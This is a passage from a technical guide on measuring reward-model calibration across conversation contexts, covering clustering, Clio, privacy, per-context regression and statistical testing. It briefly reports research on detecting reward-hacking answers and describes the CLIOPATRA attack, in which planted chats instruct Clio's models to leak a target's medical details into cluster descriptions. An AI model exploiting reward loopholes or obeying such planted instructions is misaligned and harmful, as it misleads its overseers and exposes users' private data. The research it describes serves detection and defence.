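The algorithm therefore always stops, but the result can depend on where the centres started. A common precaution is to run it from several starting positions and keep the result with the lowest total.

k-means handles rare contexts badly, because splitting a large group often lowers the total more than giving a small group its own centre. Suppose that 10,000 coding conversations form a bell curve along one dimension, and 100 conversations about something else lie off to one side. By a rough calculation, k-means with two centres will cut the coding conversations in half unless the small group is about nine standard deviations from the middle.

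Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) encountered this imbalance with a different kind of data in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*. They used k-means to separate genuine solutions to reasoning problems from answers that exploited a loophole. Detection got worse once more than 90% of the answers exploited the loophole, because k-means favoured groups of more equal size.

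Density-based clustering is the main alternative. A widely used version, HDBSCAN, finds regions where vectors are crowded together. In effect, it links all the vectors in crowded regions that are closer than some distance, then gradually reduces that distance. Large groups break up into smaller ones, and HDBSCAN keeps the groups that persist over a wide range of distances. The developer sets a minimum group size instead of k, and vectors in sparse regions stay unassigned.

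HDBSCAN can put a rare but distinctive context in its own group, however many coding conversations there are. It works less well when topics blend into each other, because the conversations in between link the groups together. Tamkin and colleagues describe conversations as a continuum without clear gaps, and found that k-means divided it surprisingly well. A developer who uses HDBSCAN should treat the conversations it leaves unassigned as a separate context, or nobody will check the reward model on them.

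### Clusters that a language model names and merges

A developer can learn little from a list of vectors without a description of what the conversations have in common. In Clio, language models write these descriptions. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that running Clio on 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

A small model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user is asking for, in at most two sentences. Anthropic calls each such question a facet. An embedding model turns the answer into a vector of 768 numbers, and k-means groups the vectors. The wording of the question therefore affects which conversations are grouped together. If the question is about prompting style, a tax query and a request for a poem may end up in the same cluster.

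A larger model then writes a name and description for each cluster. It receives 50 random summaries from the cluster and the 50 summaries outside it that are closest to the cluster's centre. The name and description must fit the first set and distinguish it from the second.

There can be thousands of clusters, too many for one prompt, so k-means groups their descriptions into neighbourhoods of about 40. The model proposes broader categories for each neighbourhood, removes duplicates, assigns each cluster to a category, and renames the categories to match their contents. Repeating this gives a hierarchy. With L levels, the number of clusters changes from one level to the next by a factor of roughly

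(number at the top / number at the bottom)^(1 / (L − 1))

so three levels with 1,000 clusters at the bottom and 10 at the top have about 100 in the middle. Tamkin and colleagues also tried HDBSCAN for building the hierarchy, but the results were worse. For reward model checks, the hierarchy gives developers a fallback when a cluster has too few labels, because they can start with its parent category.

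The researchers checked each step by hand. Summaries were accurate for 93% of randomly chosen conversations, and on average 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there. They also generated 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages from 20 known categories. Clio formed its own clusters and assigned each one to one of the 20 categories. This put 94% of the conversations in the correct category, compared with 5% for random guessing.

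That test was fairly easy because Clio received the correct list of categories for the final step, and the conversations had been written to fit them. When Clio also had to generate the categories, most were sensible, but a significant share of the geopolitics conversations were placed in "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues". In that cluster, a reward model's error on political questions would be averaged with its error on technical support. A reward model check also needs clusters in which people want the same kind of answer, and the validation didn't test for that.

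### Privacy and what it costs

Clio has four layers of privacy protection. It instructs the model that summarises conversations to omit private information, drops clusters with too few accounts or conversations, gives similar instructions to the model that names clusters, and uses another model to remove any cluster whose description still contains private details. In a test on 5,000 conversations, an automated auditor found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions.

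*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) attacked a local copy of Clio, with artificial medical chats as targets. The attacker knows a person's age, gender and one symptom, and plants chats that resemble that person's. The attacker plants one fewer chat than the minimum cluster size, so the cluster survives only if the target's chat joins it. The planted chats also instruct the language models to reveal the target's illness in the cluster description. The attack extracted the medical history from up to 65% of the target chats, with almost no false claims. The automated auditor missed major leaks.

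Anthropic, which now calls the system Anthropic Insights, considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile, because the planted chats would have to be selected in a random sample from a very large volume of traffic. It also commissioned an audit from a group at Imperial College London, which could not identify any users from the published clusters. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider an attacker who plants conversations. The two results are compatible because the auditors worked only from published output.

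The protections make a reward model harder to check. Minimum cluster sizes remove rare contexts, and people cannot label conversations they are not allowed to read. Anthropic (2026) reports that in its pilot with outside researchers, badly worded questions produced misleading categories, and the errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the underlying conversations.

A developer could still run the reward model inside the protected system and export only its average score or prediction for each cluster. For the labels, they could use conversations from people who have agreed to let others read them, or write new prompts that match a cluster's description. The new prompts may differ from real ones in ways that affect the reward model.

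### Clustering on the prompt or the response

The developer can cluster on the prompts, the responses or both. The prompt, including any earlier turns of the conversation, is usually the better choice for finding contexts.

Clustering on the responses can hide miscalibration. Suppose a reward model gives too much credit for length when people ask for relationship advice. If the clusters depend on the response, long answers may end up in one cluster and short answers in another. Length then varies little within each cluster, which makes its effect on the score hard to estimate. If the standard deviation of the length differences between paired responses falls from 200 words to 20, the developer needs about 100 times as many pairs to estimate the effect equally well.

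The responses also change when the policy changes. After another round of reinforcement learning, clusters based on the old responses may no longer match anything the assistant writes, but users will probably still ask for relationship advice.

Contexts can end up depending on the assistant's response without the developer noticing. Clio's summarising model reads the whole transcript, and some example summaries in its instructions mention that the assistant refused or took several attempts to get the right answer. Summaries like these could put failed and successful conversations on the same topic into different contexts. A developer who wants contexts based on what users ask for should remove the final response before summarising and change the examples.

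Clustering by response makes sense when the aim is to find a kind of behaviour. Wang and colleagues wanted to detect answers that exploited loopholes, even when the written reasoning looked plausible. They computed how a language model's parameters would have to change to make each answer more likely, compressed each result into a short vector, and clustered the vectors into two groups. A language model, used in place of a human expert, inspected the 16 answers nearest each group's centre and decided which group contained the exploits. On logic problems, the method achieved an F1 score (which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms) of about 80%, compared with about 60% for the better of two existing methods. A developer could first use prompts to identify a context, then cluster the responses within it in a similar way.

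### Slice discovery

Slice discovery methods use a model's errors to form the groups. Much of the early work dealt with image classifiers. Domino (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) fits a mixture model jointly to the examples' embeddings, correct labels and predicted labels, so it groups examples that look alike and on which the model makes the same kind of mistake. Spotlight (d'Eon and colleagues, 2022) searches the model's own representation of the data for the region with the highest average loss, subject to a minimum size, and then looks for another.

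Slice discovery could use the reward model's training loss on each pair as its measure of error. It could then find an error that spans topics, such as one affecting all requests for short answers. But this requires a preference label for every pair, so slice discovery cannot be the first step with unlabelled traffic.

Dividing the data into many contexts can also make a calibrated reward model look miscalibrated. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model predicts a 70% chance that people will agree with its choice in each of 10,000 pairs, and a developer divides the pairs at random into 100 groups of 100. The agreement rate in each group has a standard error of 4.6 points. The lowest of the 100 rates will typically be about 2.5 standard errors below 70%, at 58 or 59%. This looks like an error of more than 11 points, but the agreement rate on new pairs from the same source would be close to 70%.

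A method that searches for groups on which the reward model has low accuracy can be much more misleading than random division. In the extreme case, it could put the roughly 3,000 pairs on which people disagreed with the model into one group, and the model's accuracy on that group would be 0%.

The developer therefore has to test the groups on fresh data. They can search for groups in one half of the labelled pairs, write down a rule for membership, and measure the calibration gap in the other half. The rule may use only the content of a conversation, because selecting pairs by their error would produce a false gap in the second half too. All the conversations from one user should stay in the same half, because one person's unusual taste could otherwise appear in both.

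### How many clusters, and for how long

The number of clusters depends on how many labels the developer can collect. With 20,000 labels and 1,000 clusters, each cluster gets 20 labels, and an agreement rate of 70% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. With 50 clusters, each gets 400 labels, and the standard error falls to 2.3 points. Tamkin and colleagues adjust the number of clusters to the size of the data set but do not publish their values, because people coordinating abuse could use them to stay below the volume at which a cluster would appear.

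A context that exists only in one run of the algorithm is a poor basis for changing a reward model, so developers should repeat the clustering with different starting points and samples. The Rand index compares two runs. It is the share of all possible pairs of conversations that both runs treat alike, either by putting the two conversations together or by keeping them apart. With many clusters, the raw figure is misleadingly high, because nearly all pairs are apart in both runs. Two random divisions into 100 equal groups agree on 0.01² + 0.99² = 98% of pairs. The adjusted Rand index corrects for this:

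adjusted index = (index − index expected by chance) / (1 − index expected by chance)

A value of 0 then means chance agreement, and 1 means the runs are identical. In systems like Clio, the cluster names may also change between runs even if the clusters don't, because the model that names them receives a random sample of summaries and doesn't always give the same output for the same input. Before collecting labels, the developer should save the cluster centres or written descriptions and use them to assign all later conversations.

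A single conversation can also span several contexts. For example, someone may start by debugging a script and end up asking how to deal with a difficult manager. In the manual review of Clio, the main failure was summaries that left out some of the user's requests in long conversations. Even when the summary is complete, k-means puts each conversation in exactly one cluster. Since a reward model scores one response at a time, a developer can partly avoid these problems by summarising what the user wants at the turn being scored. Contexts can also overlap, which calls for multicalibration methods.

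The sampling method also affects the mix. Tamkin and colleagues sometimes sampled the assistant's outputs and sometimes whole conversations. Sampling outputs makes a conversation with 20 replies up to 20 times as likely to enter the sample as one with a single reply. This is reasonable for a reward model that will score every reply, but a few very long conversations can make up much of a context's data.

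New uses appear over time, and k-means will assign them to the nearest existing centre however far away it is. Conversations from a new feature for rehearsing job interviews could be assigned to the relationship advice cluster, and that cluster's measured gap would change even if the reward model hadn't. Developers can watch for this by tracking how far new conversations lie from their centres, and they can cluster the distant ones separately. Planned changes are easier to handle. In October 2024, when Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, it ran Clio on a large sample of conversations that used the feature.

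Classifiers and facet questions need rechecking too. In Anthropic's pilot, the outside researchers first tested their questions on WildChat, a public set of conversations that leans towards casual and creative use. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic.

### Which contexts to label first

Even 50 contexts may be more than a developer can label properly. One inexpensive way to choose is to score the same responses with two reward models and look for contexts where they disagree. If the models predict probabilities p₁ and p₂ for a pair, and the true rate is p, then

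|p₁ − p₂| ≤ |p₁ − p| + |p₂ − p|

If the predictions differ by 20 points, at least one model must be wrong by 10 points or more. The developer can conclude this without any labels, but needs labels to find out which model is wrong.

Tamkin and colleagues compared two scorers by cluster in this way, although neither was a reward model. One was a language model that rated how concerning each conversation was, and the other was the set of classifiers Anthropic uses to flag harmful conversations. Their average scores correlated at 0.71 across clusters, and the clusters where they diverged pointed to possible mistakes by the classifiers.

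Agreement between reward models is much weaker evidence, because they may have learned the same mistake. Suppose each model's error in the reward difference is the sum of a shared part s and a separate part, u₁ or u₂. The disagreement between them is

(s + u₁) − (s + u₂) = u₁ − u₂

and the shared part cancels, however large it is. If two models trained on the same labels both give too much credit for length, they may both predict 73% for a longer answer that is no better than its rival. Their disagreement is zero, but both are 23 points too high.

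The second reward model should come from different preference data and, ideally, different annotators, because retraining the same model with another random seed mostly reveals errors that the two versions don't share. Even models from different developers can share data or have learned from labels written by the same language model, so they may make the same errors. Developers should therefore spend part of the labelling budget on randomly chosen contexts, including ones where the models agree.

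### Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competition

*Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, January 2026) uses disagreement between reward models to rank them with few labels. The researchers drew 1,000 prompts from a pool based on six benchmarks, including sets of mathematics, coding and general knowledge questions. They had rewritten the prompts in the pool to be more varied and complex, so that the reward models were less likely to have seen them before. Five language models, drawn from a set of 20, answered each prompt, giving 10 possible pairs of responses per prompt and 10,000 in total.

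Ten reward models scored the responses. The researchers rescaled each model's scores so that its lowest was 0 and its highest was 1. For reward models A and B, they then calculated the discrepancy on each pair of responses:

discrepancy = |[A(first) − A(second)] − [B(first) − B(second)]|

One prompt asked what happens if a single lemming jumps off a cliff. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored the shorter answer 0.907 and the longer one 0.319, while ArmoRM scored them 0.596 and 0.745. Subtracting the longer answer's score from the shorter one's gives 0.588 for Skywork and −0.149 for ArmoRM, so the discrepancy is |0.588 − (−0.149)| = 0.737.

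For each of the 45 possible pairings of reward models, the researchers kept the 10 pairs of responses with the largest discrepancy, which left 450 cases to judge. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, served as the oracle and chose the better response in each case. A reward model won a case when it agreed with the oracle and its opponent did not. The researchers then used the Bradley-Terry formula to rank the reward models by their wins.

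The researchers checked the oracle on 200 cases, where it agreed with the majority vote of three human experts in language processing 94.5% of the time. Two other language models agreed with the vote 92.5% and 93% of the time. This supports the oracle's choices on these prompts, but three experts from one field are a narrow sample of human preferences. For example, the oracle preferred the longer lemming answer, but people who wanted a quick reply might have preferred the shorter one.

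The ranking differed substantially from RewardBench 2's. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B came first, agreeing with the oracle on 91.6% of its cases. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B did much worse than on the benchmark and came last, with 24.9%. This doesn't mean it is wrong three times out of four in ordinary use, because the rates only cover cases where two models prefer different responses. Exactly one of the two agrees with the oracle in each case, so the rates have to average about 50%, as the ten published figures do.

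The results also give mixed evidence that related reward models share errors. Three of the ten models belong to the Skywork-V2 series, and they ranked seventh, ninth and tenth. They use several different base models, but common training data could explain their rankings. However, two older Skywork models ranked first and sixth.

Rankings from only five selected cases per pairing were very similar to rankings from 100, and they stayed stable when the researchers repeated the procedure with new prompts and language models. Rankings from randomly chosen cases varied much more.

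The rescaling step uses a reward model's lowest and highest scores, which depend partly on the constants that preference training leaves undetermined for each prompt. A single prompt with an unusually low constant widens the model's range and shrinks all its rescaled differences. A developer who uses Bradley-Terry reward models could avoid this by comparing predicted probabilities, in which the constants cancel.

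To choose contexts, a developer would also have to change the method to select clusters by their average disagreement, since Luo and colleagues rank models over the whole pool of prompts. The developer should then label a random sample of pairs from the chosen cluster. The most disputed pairs help show which of two models is better, but they are too unusual to show how well calibrated either model is in that context.

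Luo and colleagues also fine-tuned a reward model on 4,500 disputed cases, using the oracle's choices as labels. Its overall score on RewardBench 2 rose from 56.8% to 59.9%. Its score rose by 4.5 points on mathematics, but fell by 1.6 points on safety and 5.4 points on the Focus category.

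## Fitting a predictor in each context

Once a developer has contexts and labelled pairs, the next step is to fit a small statistical model in each context. This per-context predictor is a logistic regression with only a few coefficients. For context c, it is

logit P(A preferred) = b_c × (r(A) − r(B)) + w_c × (f(A) − f(B))

The logit of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)), the inverse of the sigmoid. A probability of 50% has a logit of 0, and 70% has a logit of 0.85. The feature f can be any measurable property of a response, such as its length or whether it agrees with the user (1 if it does, 0 if it doesn't). The developer can add more features, each with its own weight.

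### What the coefficients mean

In the Bradley-Terry formula, the logit of the predicted probability is the reward difference. So if the reward model is calibrated in a context for all feature values, the regression should give b_c = 1 and w_c = 0, apart from sampling noise.

A b_c below 1 means the reward model is overconfident in that context. At b_c = 0.5, when two responses differ in reward by 2, people prefer the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, while the reward model predicts 88%. A b_c above 1 means the reward model is underconfident, and a b_c near 0 means its scores carry almost no information about what people choose in that context.

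A negative w_c means that the reward model gives the feature too much credit. Suppose it adds β to the score for a feature that is worth only α to people, and gets the rest of the reward difference, q, right. Then its reward difference is q + β × f, where f is now the difference in the feature, and the true logit is

q + α × f = (q + β × f) + (α − β) × f

So b_c is 1, and w_c is α − β, the feature's value to people minus its weight in the reward model.

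In an invented example, a developer has 384 labelled pairs about relationship advice. In 96 of them, one response agrees with the user and the other doesn't. The reward model's probabilities imply the agreeing response should win about 67 of the 96 comparisons, but it wins 54. The regression gives b_c = 1 and w_c = −0.6, with a standard error of 0.22. When the reward model gives the agreeing response a 70% chance, the corrected logit is 0.85 − 0.6 = 0.25, which corresponds to a 56% chance. When it gives the other response a 70% chance, that response's corrected chance is 81%.

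People should see the two responses in random order. Otherwise a habit of choosing the first response could look like a preference for some feature that first responses tend to have. The developer can measure this habit by adding a constant to the regression, but then the order in the data file must also be random. Many data sets list the preferred response first, and the constant would then explain every label. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports little bias towards either side among voters on Chatbot Arena.

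Even if b_c = 1 and w_c = 0, the model could still be miscalibrated on a feature that nobody measured.

### Regressing the reward itself

A cheaper analysis uses no human labels and regresses the reward on features. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, did this for a small reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project, on the 160,800 pairs in Anthropic's public preference data. GPT-4 Turbo marked every text for 19 features, and the researchers fitted

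reward = constant for the prompt + Σ β × feature

The constants account for the part of the score that preference training does not determine. The weight β for harmlessness was 2.09, so a harmless text scored 2.09 points higher than a harmful one whose other features were the same. The weight was −0.85 in an earlier version of the reward model that had not been trained on these pairs. The weight for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81.

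These weights show what the model rewards, but not whether those rewards match people's preferences. A reward difference of 2.09 predicts that people will choose the harmless response 89% of the time. If they choose it 89% of the time in one context but only 65% in another, the weight is correct in the first and 1.47 too large in the second.

Revel and colleagues also ran a regression that does use the human labels. It uses features of the preferred and rejected responses to predict whether the reward model agrees with a label. The reward model disagreed with 26% of the labels, more often when the rejected response had good qualities, such as being harmless or eloquent.

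A perfectly calibrated model would produce the same pattern. If it correctly predicts that people will choose the harmless response 89% of the time, they still reject it 11% of the time, and in those pairs the model disagrees with the label. The regression leaves out the size of the reward difference, so it can't separate these expected disagreements from those caused by a wrong weight. Label noise may also explain some of the disagreement. When GPT-4 Turbo rated one response better, its choice matched the human label on 86% of the pairs that both versions of the reward model got right, and on 34% of the pairs that both got wrong.

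### Finding features that matter to people

Researchers have more often regressed human choices on features, without including any reward. In an influential early example, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined whether preference data encourage sycophancy, which means seeking approval by, for example, telling users what they already believe. GPT-4 compared responses on 23 features, using 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data. Each feature took the value +1, 0 or −1, depending on which response had more of it.

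The researchers fitted a Bayesian logistic regression, which starts from a prior belief about each weight and updates it with the data. Their prior was centred on zero and pulled small effects towards it. The fitted model correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. A single feature changed the probability that people preferred a response by up to about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one.

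This was one pooled regression, so the preference for agreement could be stronger in some contexts than in others. It also describes people rather than a reward model. A reward model that had learned people's preference for agreement exactly would have a w_c of zero for agreement and still be sycophantic, because the per-context regression measures departures from the labels and doesn't test whether the labels can be trusted.

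Sharma and colleagues chose their features in advance, so they could only find effects they had thought of. In *VibeCheck*, Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o read small batches of paired responses and propose ways in which two chatbots differ, such as formal versus friendly. Two other language models then scored each pair on each trait with the responses in both orders, and a model's score counted as zero if its choice changed with the order. The researchers dropped traits on which the two models agreed little better than chance, and fitted a logistic regression to human choices from Chatbot Arena. The regression predicted 61% of held-out choices.

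VibeCheck then repeats the search on pairs where its regression failed to tell the two chatbots apart, to find traits that the first round missed. A developer could do the same with pairs that the per-context regression gets wrong, as long as the final test uses other data.

*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) used a sparse autoencoder to find features. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that describes each pair of responses with a few active features from a longer list, here about 4 out of 32. Its input was the difference between the two responses' embeddings. A language model named each feature after reading five pairs in which that feature was strong. A logistic regression then estimated each feature's effect on human choices, holding the difference in length constant.

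The same feature could have opposite effects in different data sets. Flippant jokes made people more likely to choose a response on Reddit and Chatbot Arena, but less likely in Anthropic's data.

A feature can also predict preference for a reason that holds only in some conversations. In Community, mentioning sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 points. The prompts had little to do with sustainability, and Movva and colleagues doubt that the annotators were hostile to environmental concerns, since three quarters of them described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model that learned this penalty would also apply it to questions about recycling, where w_c should be positive.

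Data sets are only a rough substitute for contexts, since they also differ in who labelled the pairs, which models wrote the responses and what the conversations are about. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that Community has relatively more material about morality, relationships and self-perception, while factual claims dominate Anthropic's data. A difference between data sets in how much people reward agreement could come from any of these factors.

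Many preferences also change little from one source to another. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measured how strongly three data sets favour various traits, and found broadly similar strengths for most traits. Politeness was an exception. Its strength was 0.14 and 0.15 in two data sets, but 0.01 in data from Chatbot Arena.

### Slopes that depend on the kind of pair

The closest published equivalent of b_c comes from work on chatbots. Chatbot Arena's leaderboard gives each chatbot one Bradley-Terry score, and *AutoEval Done Right* (2024) notes that the standard way to estimate such scores is itself a logistic regression. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, used 1.8 million Arena votes to test whether one score per chatbot is enough. They multiplied the score difference by a factor that depends on how closely the two chatbots are related:

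logit P(i beats j) = k × (score of i − score of j)

With k set to 1 for unrelated chatbots, the estimated k was 1.37 for two versions of the same model, 1.26 for two sizes of one generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same company. At k = 1.37, a predicted 70% becomes 76%. One explanation is that closely related models share most of their qualities, so voters compare them on the few details that differ.

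The researchers also checked the leaderboard's predictions on held-out votes between related chatbots, by fitting

logit P = a + slope × predicted logit

The slope was 1.09, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.06 to 1.14, so the predictions were slightly underconfident. Letting k vary lowered the slope to 1.04.

If reward models behave the same way, b_c could differ between two contexts for a reason unrelated to their subject. One context might contain mostly pairs of drafts from the same policy, and the other pairs from different models. A developer should therefore compare contexts with a similar mix of response sources. Bakshi and colleagues warn that their result may not carry over to reward models, because a reward model scores individual responses. They tested the idea on human preferences between summaries, but consider the test inconclusive. For two summaries from the same policy,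 k was 1.17 in the full data, but 1.02 and 1.08 when they fitted each half separately.

The slope also depends on how ties are handled. The slope of 1.37 for two versions of a model comes from dropping tied votes, and it falls to 1.19 if each tie counts as half a win for each side. The developer should choose a rule before seeing the results and use it in every context.

### Testing 40 contexts at once

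In the invented example, the weight of −0.6 is 2.7 standard errors from zero. If the developer had tested only relationship advice, this would be fairly strong evidence, because chance alone produces an estimate that far from zero only 0.64% of the time. But suppose that the developer checked 40 contexts and noticed this one because it stood out. Even if the reward model were calibrated in all of them, the chance of at least one result this extreme would be

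1 − (1 − 0.0064)^40 = 23%

The Bonferroni correction divides the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. For 40 contexts, the threshold is 0.125%, which requires an estimate at least 3.23 standard errors from zero. With a standard error of 0.22, the estimate of w_c would have to be below −0.71, so −0.6 is not significant.

Each additional feature raises the threshold that every test must meet. Testing 23 features in each of 40 contexts gives 920 tests, which raises the threshold to about 4 standard errors. It helps to choose a few features in advance and keep the rest for exploration.

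Bonferroni keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, which is more protection than a developer needs to decide where to collect more labels. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings. It ranks the results from the most to the least extreme and compares the k-th result with k times the Bonferroni threshold. Relationship advice would pass if at least five other contexts had results at least as extreme, because the threshold for the sixth is 6 × 0.125% = 0.75%.

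A developer can also collect new labels in relationship advice and test that context alone. The test then needs only the ordinary threshold of 1.96 standard errors, provided it excludes the labels that drew attention to the context.

### Partial pooling

A significance test doesn't correct the size of the estimate. The most extreme of 40 estimates probably owes some of its size to luck, so −0.6 is likely to be an exaggeration. Partial pooling corrects for this by pulling each estimate towards the average over all contexts, and it pulls uncertain estimates further. If the true weights follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation τ, and the estimate in context c has a standard error of s, then

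shrunken estimate = m + τ² / (τ² + s²) × (estimate − m)

With m = 0 and τ = 0.2, the factor is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.0484) = 0.45, and −0.6 shrinks to about −0.27. A predicted 70% should then be about 64%, compared with 56% under the raw estimate. The shrunken estimate has a standard deviation of 0.15, so its 95% range runs from −0.56 to just above zero. The reward model probably rewards agreement too much in relationship advice, but by less than half the raw estimate.

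We estimate τ from the data. Noise makes the raw estimates vary more than the true weights, by an amount we can calculate from the standard errors. If the 40 estimates had a standard deviation of 0.30, subtracting the noise variance would leave 0.30² − 0.22² = 0.042, and τ would be the square root of that, about 0.2.

The average weight over all contexts also matters. If it were −0.3, the shrunken estimate would be −0.44. Most of the error would then be common to all contexts, and the developer should correct the whole reward model before addressing relationship advice.

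Movva and colleagues used this kind of model to study differences between annotators in Community. Each annotator had a personal weight for each feature, drawn from a bell curve around the average. Annotators differed most on whether they preferred paragraphs or bullet points, where the weights had a standard deviation of 0.42, compared with 0.22 for the next largest. Most people preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. The researchers then estimated personal weights for new annotators from at most 16 conversations each, starting from the average weights. This improved predictions on those annotators' other conversations by a small but statistically significant amount. Replacing annotators with contexts and adding the reward difference would give the regression in this section.

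Bakshi and colleagues applied partial pooling to topics. They clustered Arena prompts into 20 and then 50 topics and gave each chatbot a general score plus an adjustment u for each topic. A penalty of ρ × u² kept the adjustments small. If they added this penalty to the total log loss, their main setting of ρ = 10 is equivalent to a normal prior on u with a standard deviation of 0.22. They were testing whether differences between topics explained why votes between related chatbots were so one-sided, and found that the effect remained after they included the topic adjustments.

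The method works less well when one context really is unlike the others. A bell curve with a small τ gives very large errors little probability, so the method shrinks the estimates for the contexts a developer most needs to find. More labels reduce this shrinkage. With four times as many pairs, the standard error in the example would halve to 0.11, and an estimate of −0.6 would shrink only to −0.46.

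### Coefficients that change gradually

Separate regressions treat two similar conversations as unrelated if they fall on opposite sides of a cluster border. Frick and colleagues avoid borders by training a language model to output a Bradley-Terry score for each of 130 chatbots on a given prompt. They trained it on up to 1.5 million Arena votes. On held-out votes, its improvement over the ordinary leaderboard's predictions was several times the leaderboard's improvement over guessing. They also used it to send each prompt to the chatbot with the best predicted result. In January 2025, this system reached first place on Chatbot Arena, 25 points above the previous leader.

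A developer could train a similar model to output b and w for each prompt. This model would share information between related contexts automatically, but it would need a lot of data, and the standard errors and tests above would no longer apply directly.

A simpler option is to let the weight depend on one measurable property of the situation. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) develops this idea for robots. How far a robot arm should stay from a stove depends on how hot the stove is, even though the owner's concern for safety never changes. When the stove is off, all distances should count as equally good. The method learns how the situation reshapes each feature by showing people two scenes and asking in which one the robot better respects that feature. It then fits the overall reward to ordinary preference labels with the Bradley-Terry formula. In simulations, it needed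 a tenth as many of these labels as methods that learned the effect of context implicitly. In a user study, twelve people also taught a robot their own preferences.

For a reward model, the corresponding formula is

w = w₀ + w₁ × x

where x could be how distressed the user seems, on a scale from 0 to 1. If w₀ were −0.1 and w₁ were −0.8, the reward model would give agreement slightly too much credit with calm users and far too much with very distressed ones. Two coefficients replace 40, but the formula will miss an error that doesn't follow a straight line in x. Tastes in conversation may also vary less smoothly than the danger from a stove.

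The table compares what each study fitted.

| Study | Outcome | Predictors | What can vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Human choice | 23 chosen features | Nothing |
| Dunlap and colleagues | Human choice | Discovered traits | Data set |
| Movva and colleagues | Human choice | Discovered features, length | Data set or annotator |
| Revel and colleagues | Reward, or agreement with labels | 19 features | A constant for each prompt (reward only) |
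| Bakshi and colleagues | Human choice | Chatbot scores | Topic and kind of pair |
| Frick and colleagues | Human choice | Chatbot scores | Prompt |
| Forsey-Smerek and colleagues | Human choice between robot states | Features | The robot's surroundings |

None of them regressed human choices on a reward model's score differences and response features together, context by context.

### Correlated features

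Responses that agree with the user also tend to be warm, and if the two features nearly always occur together, the regression can't tell which one people care about. The usual diagnostic is the variance inflation factor,

VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

where R² is the share of a feature's variation that the other predictors explain. The standard error grows with the square root of the VIF. Revel and colleagues removed features with a VIF above 5, at which the standard error is 2.2 times what it would be without the overlap. Removal makes the remaining estimates more precise, but it also changes their meaning. If the developer drops warmth, the weight for agreement absorbs part of its effect.

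Sharma and colleagues instead combined two features, one for matching beliefs that the user stated and one for matching beliefs that the user only implied. They reported the joint effect because the estimated weights of these two features were more strongly correlated than those of any other pair, at −0.3.

The reward difference is a predictor too, and it will correlate with any feature that the reward model rewards. Leaving out such a feature can make b_c misleading. Suppose that the reward model adds 0.9 for agreement when people's choices justify 0.3, and that the rest of the reward difference is correct, independent of agreement and equally variable. A regression on the reward difference alone would give a slope of roughly

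(1 + 0.3 × 0.9) / (1 + 0.9²) = 0.70

Rescaling the scores would be the wrong fix, even though this looks like overconfidence. Rescaling would shrink the part of the score that was right and still leave too much weight on agreement.

Errors in the feature labels usually pull w_c towards zero, so a small weight may only mean that the feature was hard to score. Revel and colleagues found that some of their labels changed when a different language model assigned them. Even with perfect labels, w_c measures only an association, and controlled edits can test whether it is causal.

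### Testing the fit on new pairs

A regression with many features will fit some of the noise in its data, so the developer should test it on pairs not used to fit it or choose its features. On these pairs, the corrected probabilities should have a slope close to 1 and predict the labels better than the original probabilities.

The second check has little power to detect moderate errors. Bakshi and colleagues calculate that, near even odds, correcting a slope from 1 to k lowers the average log loss per vote by about (k − 1)² × g² / 8, where g is the score difference. For a 10% correction and a typical score difference of half a point, the reduction is about 0.0003. This is too small to detect in most samples, even though the correction changes the predicted win rates by about one percentage point.

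Pairs from a later period are a harder test than a random half of the same data. Bakshi and colleagues estimated their multipliers on older votes and applied them unchanged to newer ones, having fixed the main analysis before running it. On votes between related chatbots, the slopes were between 1.03 and 1.11 before the correction and between 0.88 and 0.95 after it, so the correction overshot. A correction based on how similar the chatbots' answers were moved the slope from 1.11 to 1.00 in the only comparison the researchers ran, but the improvement in predicted win rates was too uncertain to establish. A correction fitted to last quarter's traffic will therefore probably need another check, especially if the policy has changed since then.

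### How many labels it takes

To estimate an agreement rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, a developer needs at most

1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 384

labelled pairs per context. For 200 contexts that comes to about 77,000.

Estimating w_c takes more, because only pairs in which the feature differs carry information about it. If that is true of a share g of n pairs, and the feature is nearly unrelated to the other predictors, the standard error is roughly

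1 / √(n × g × p(1 − p))

where p is the predicted probability. With 384 pairs, g = 25% and p = 70%, this gives the 0.22 in the invented example. The table shows how many pairs per context the developer would need for an 80% chance of detecting an error.

| True w_c | Testing one context | Testing 40 contexts, with Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 415 | 880 |
| −0.3 | 1,660 | 3,500 |

Partial pooling requires fewer labels if the contexts are similar. In the example, knowing that the true weights have a standard deviation of 0.2 provides as much information as another 480 labelled pairs in each context.

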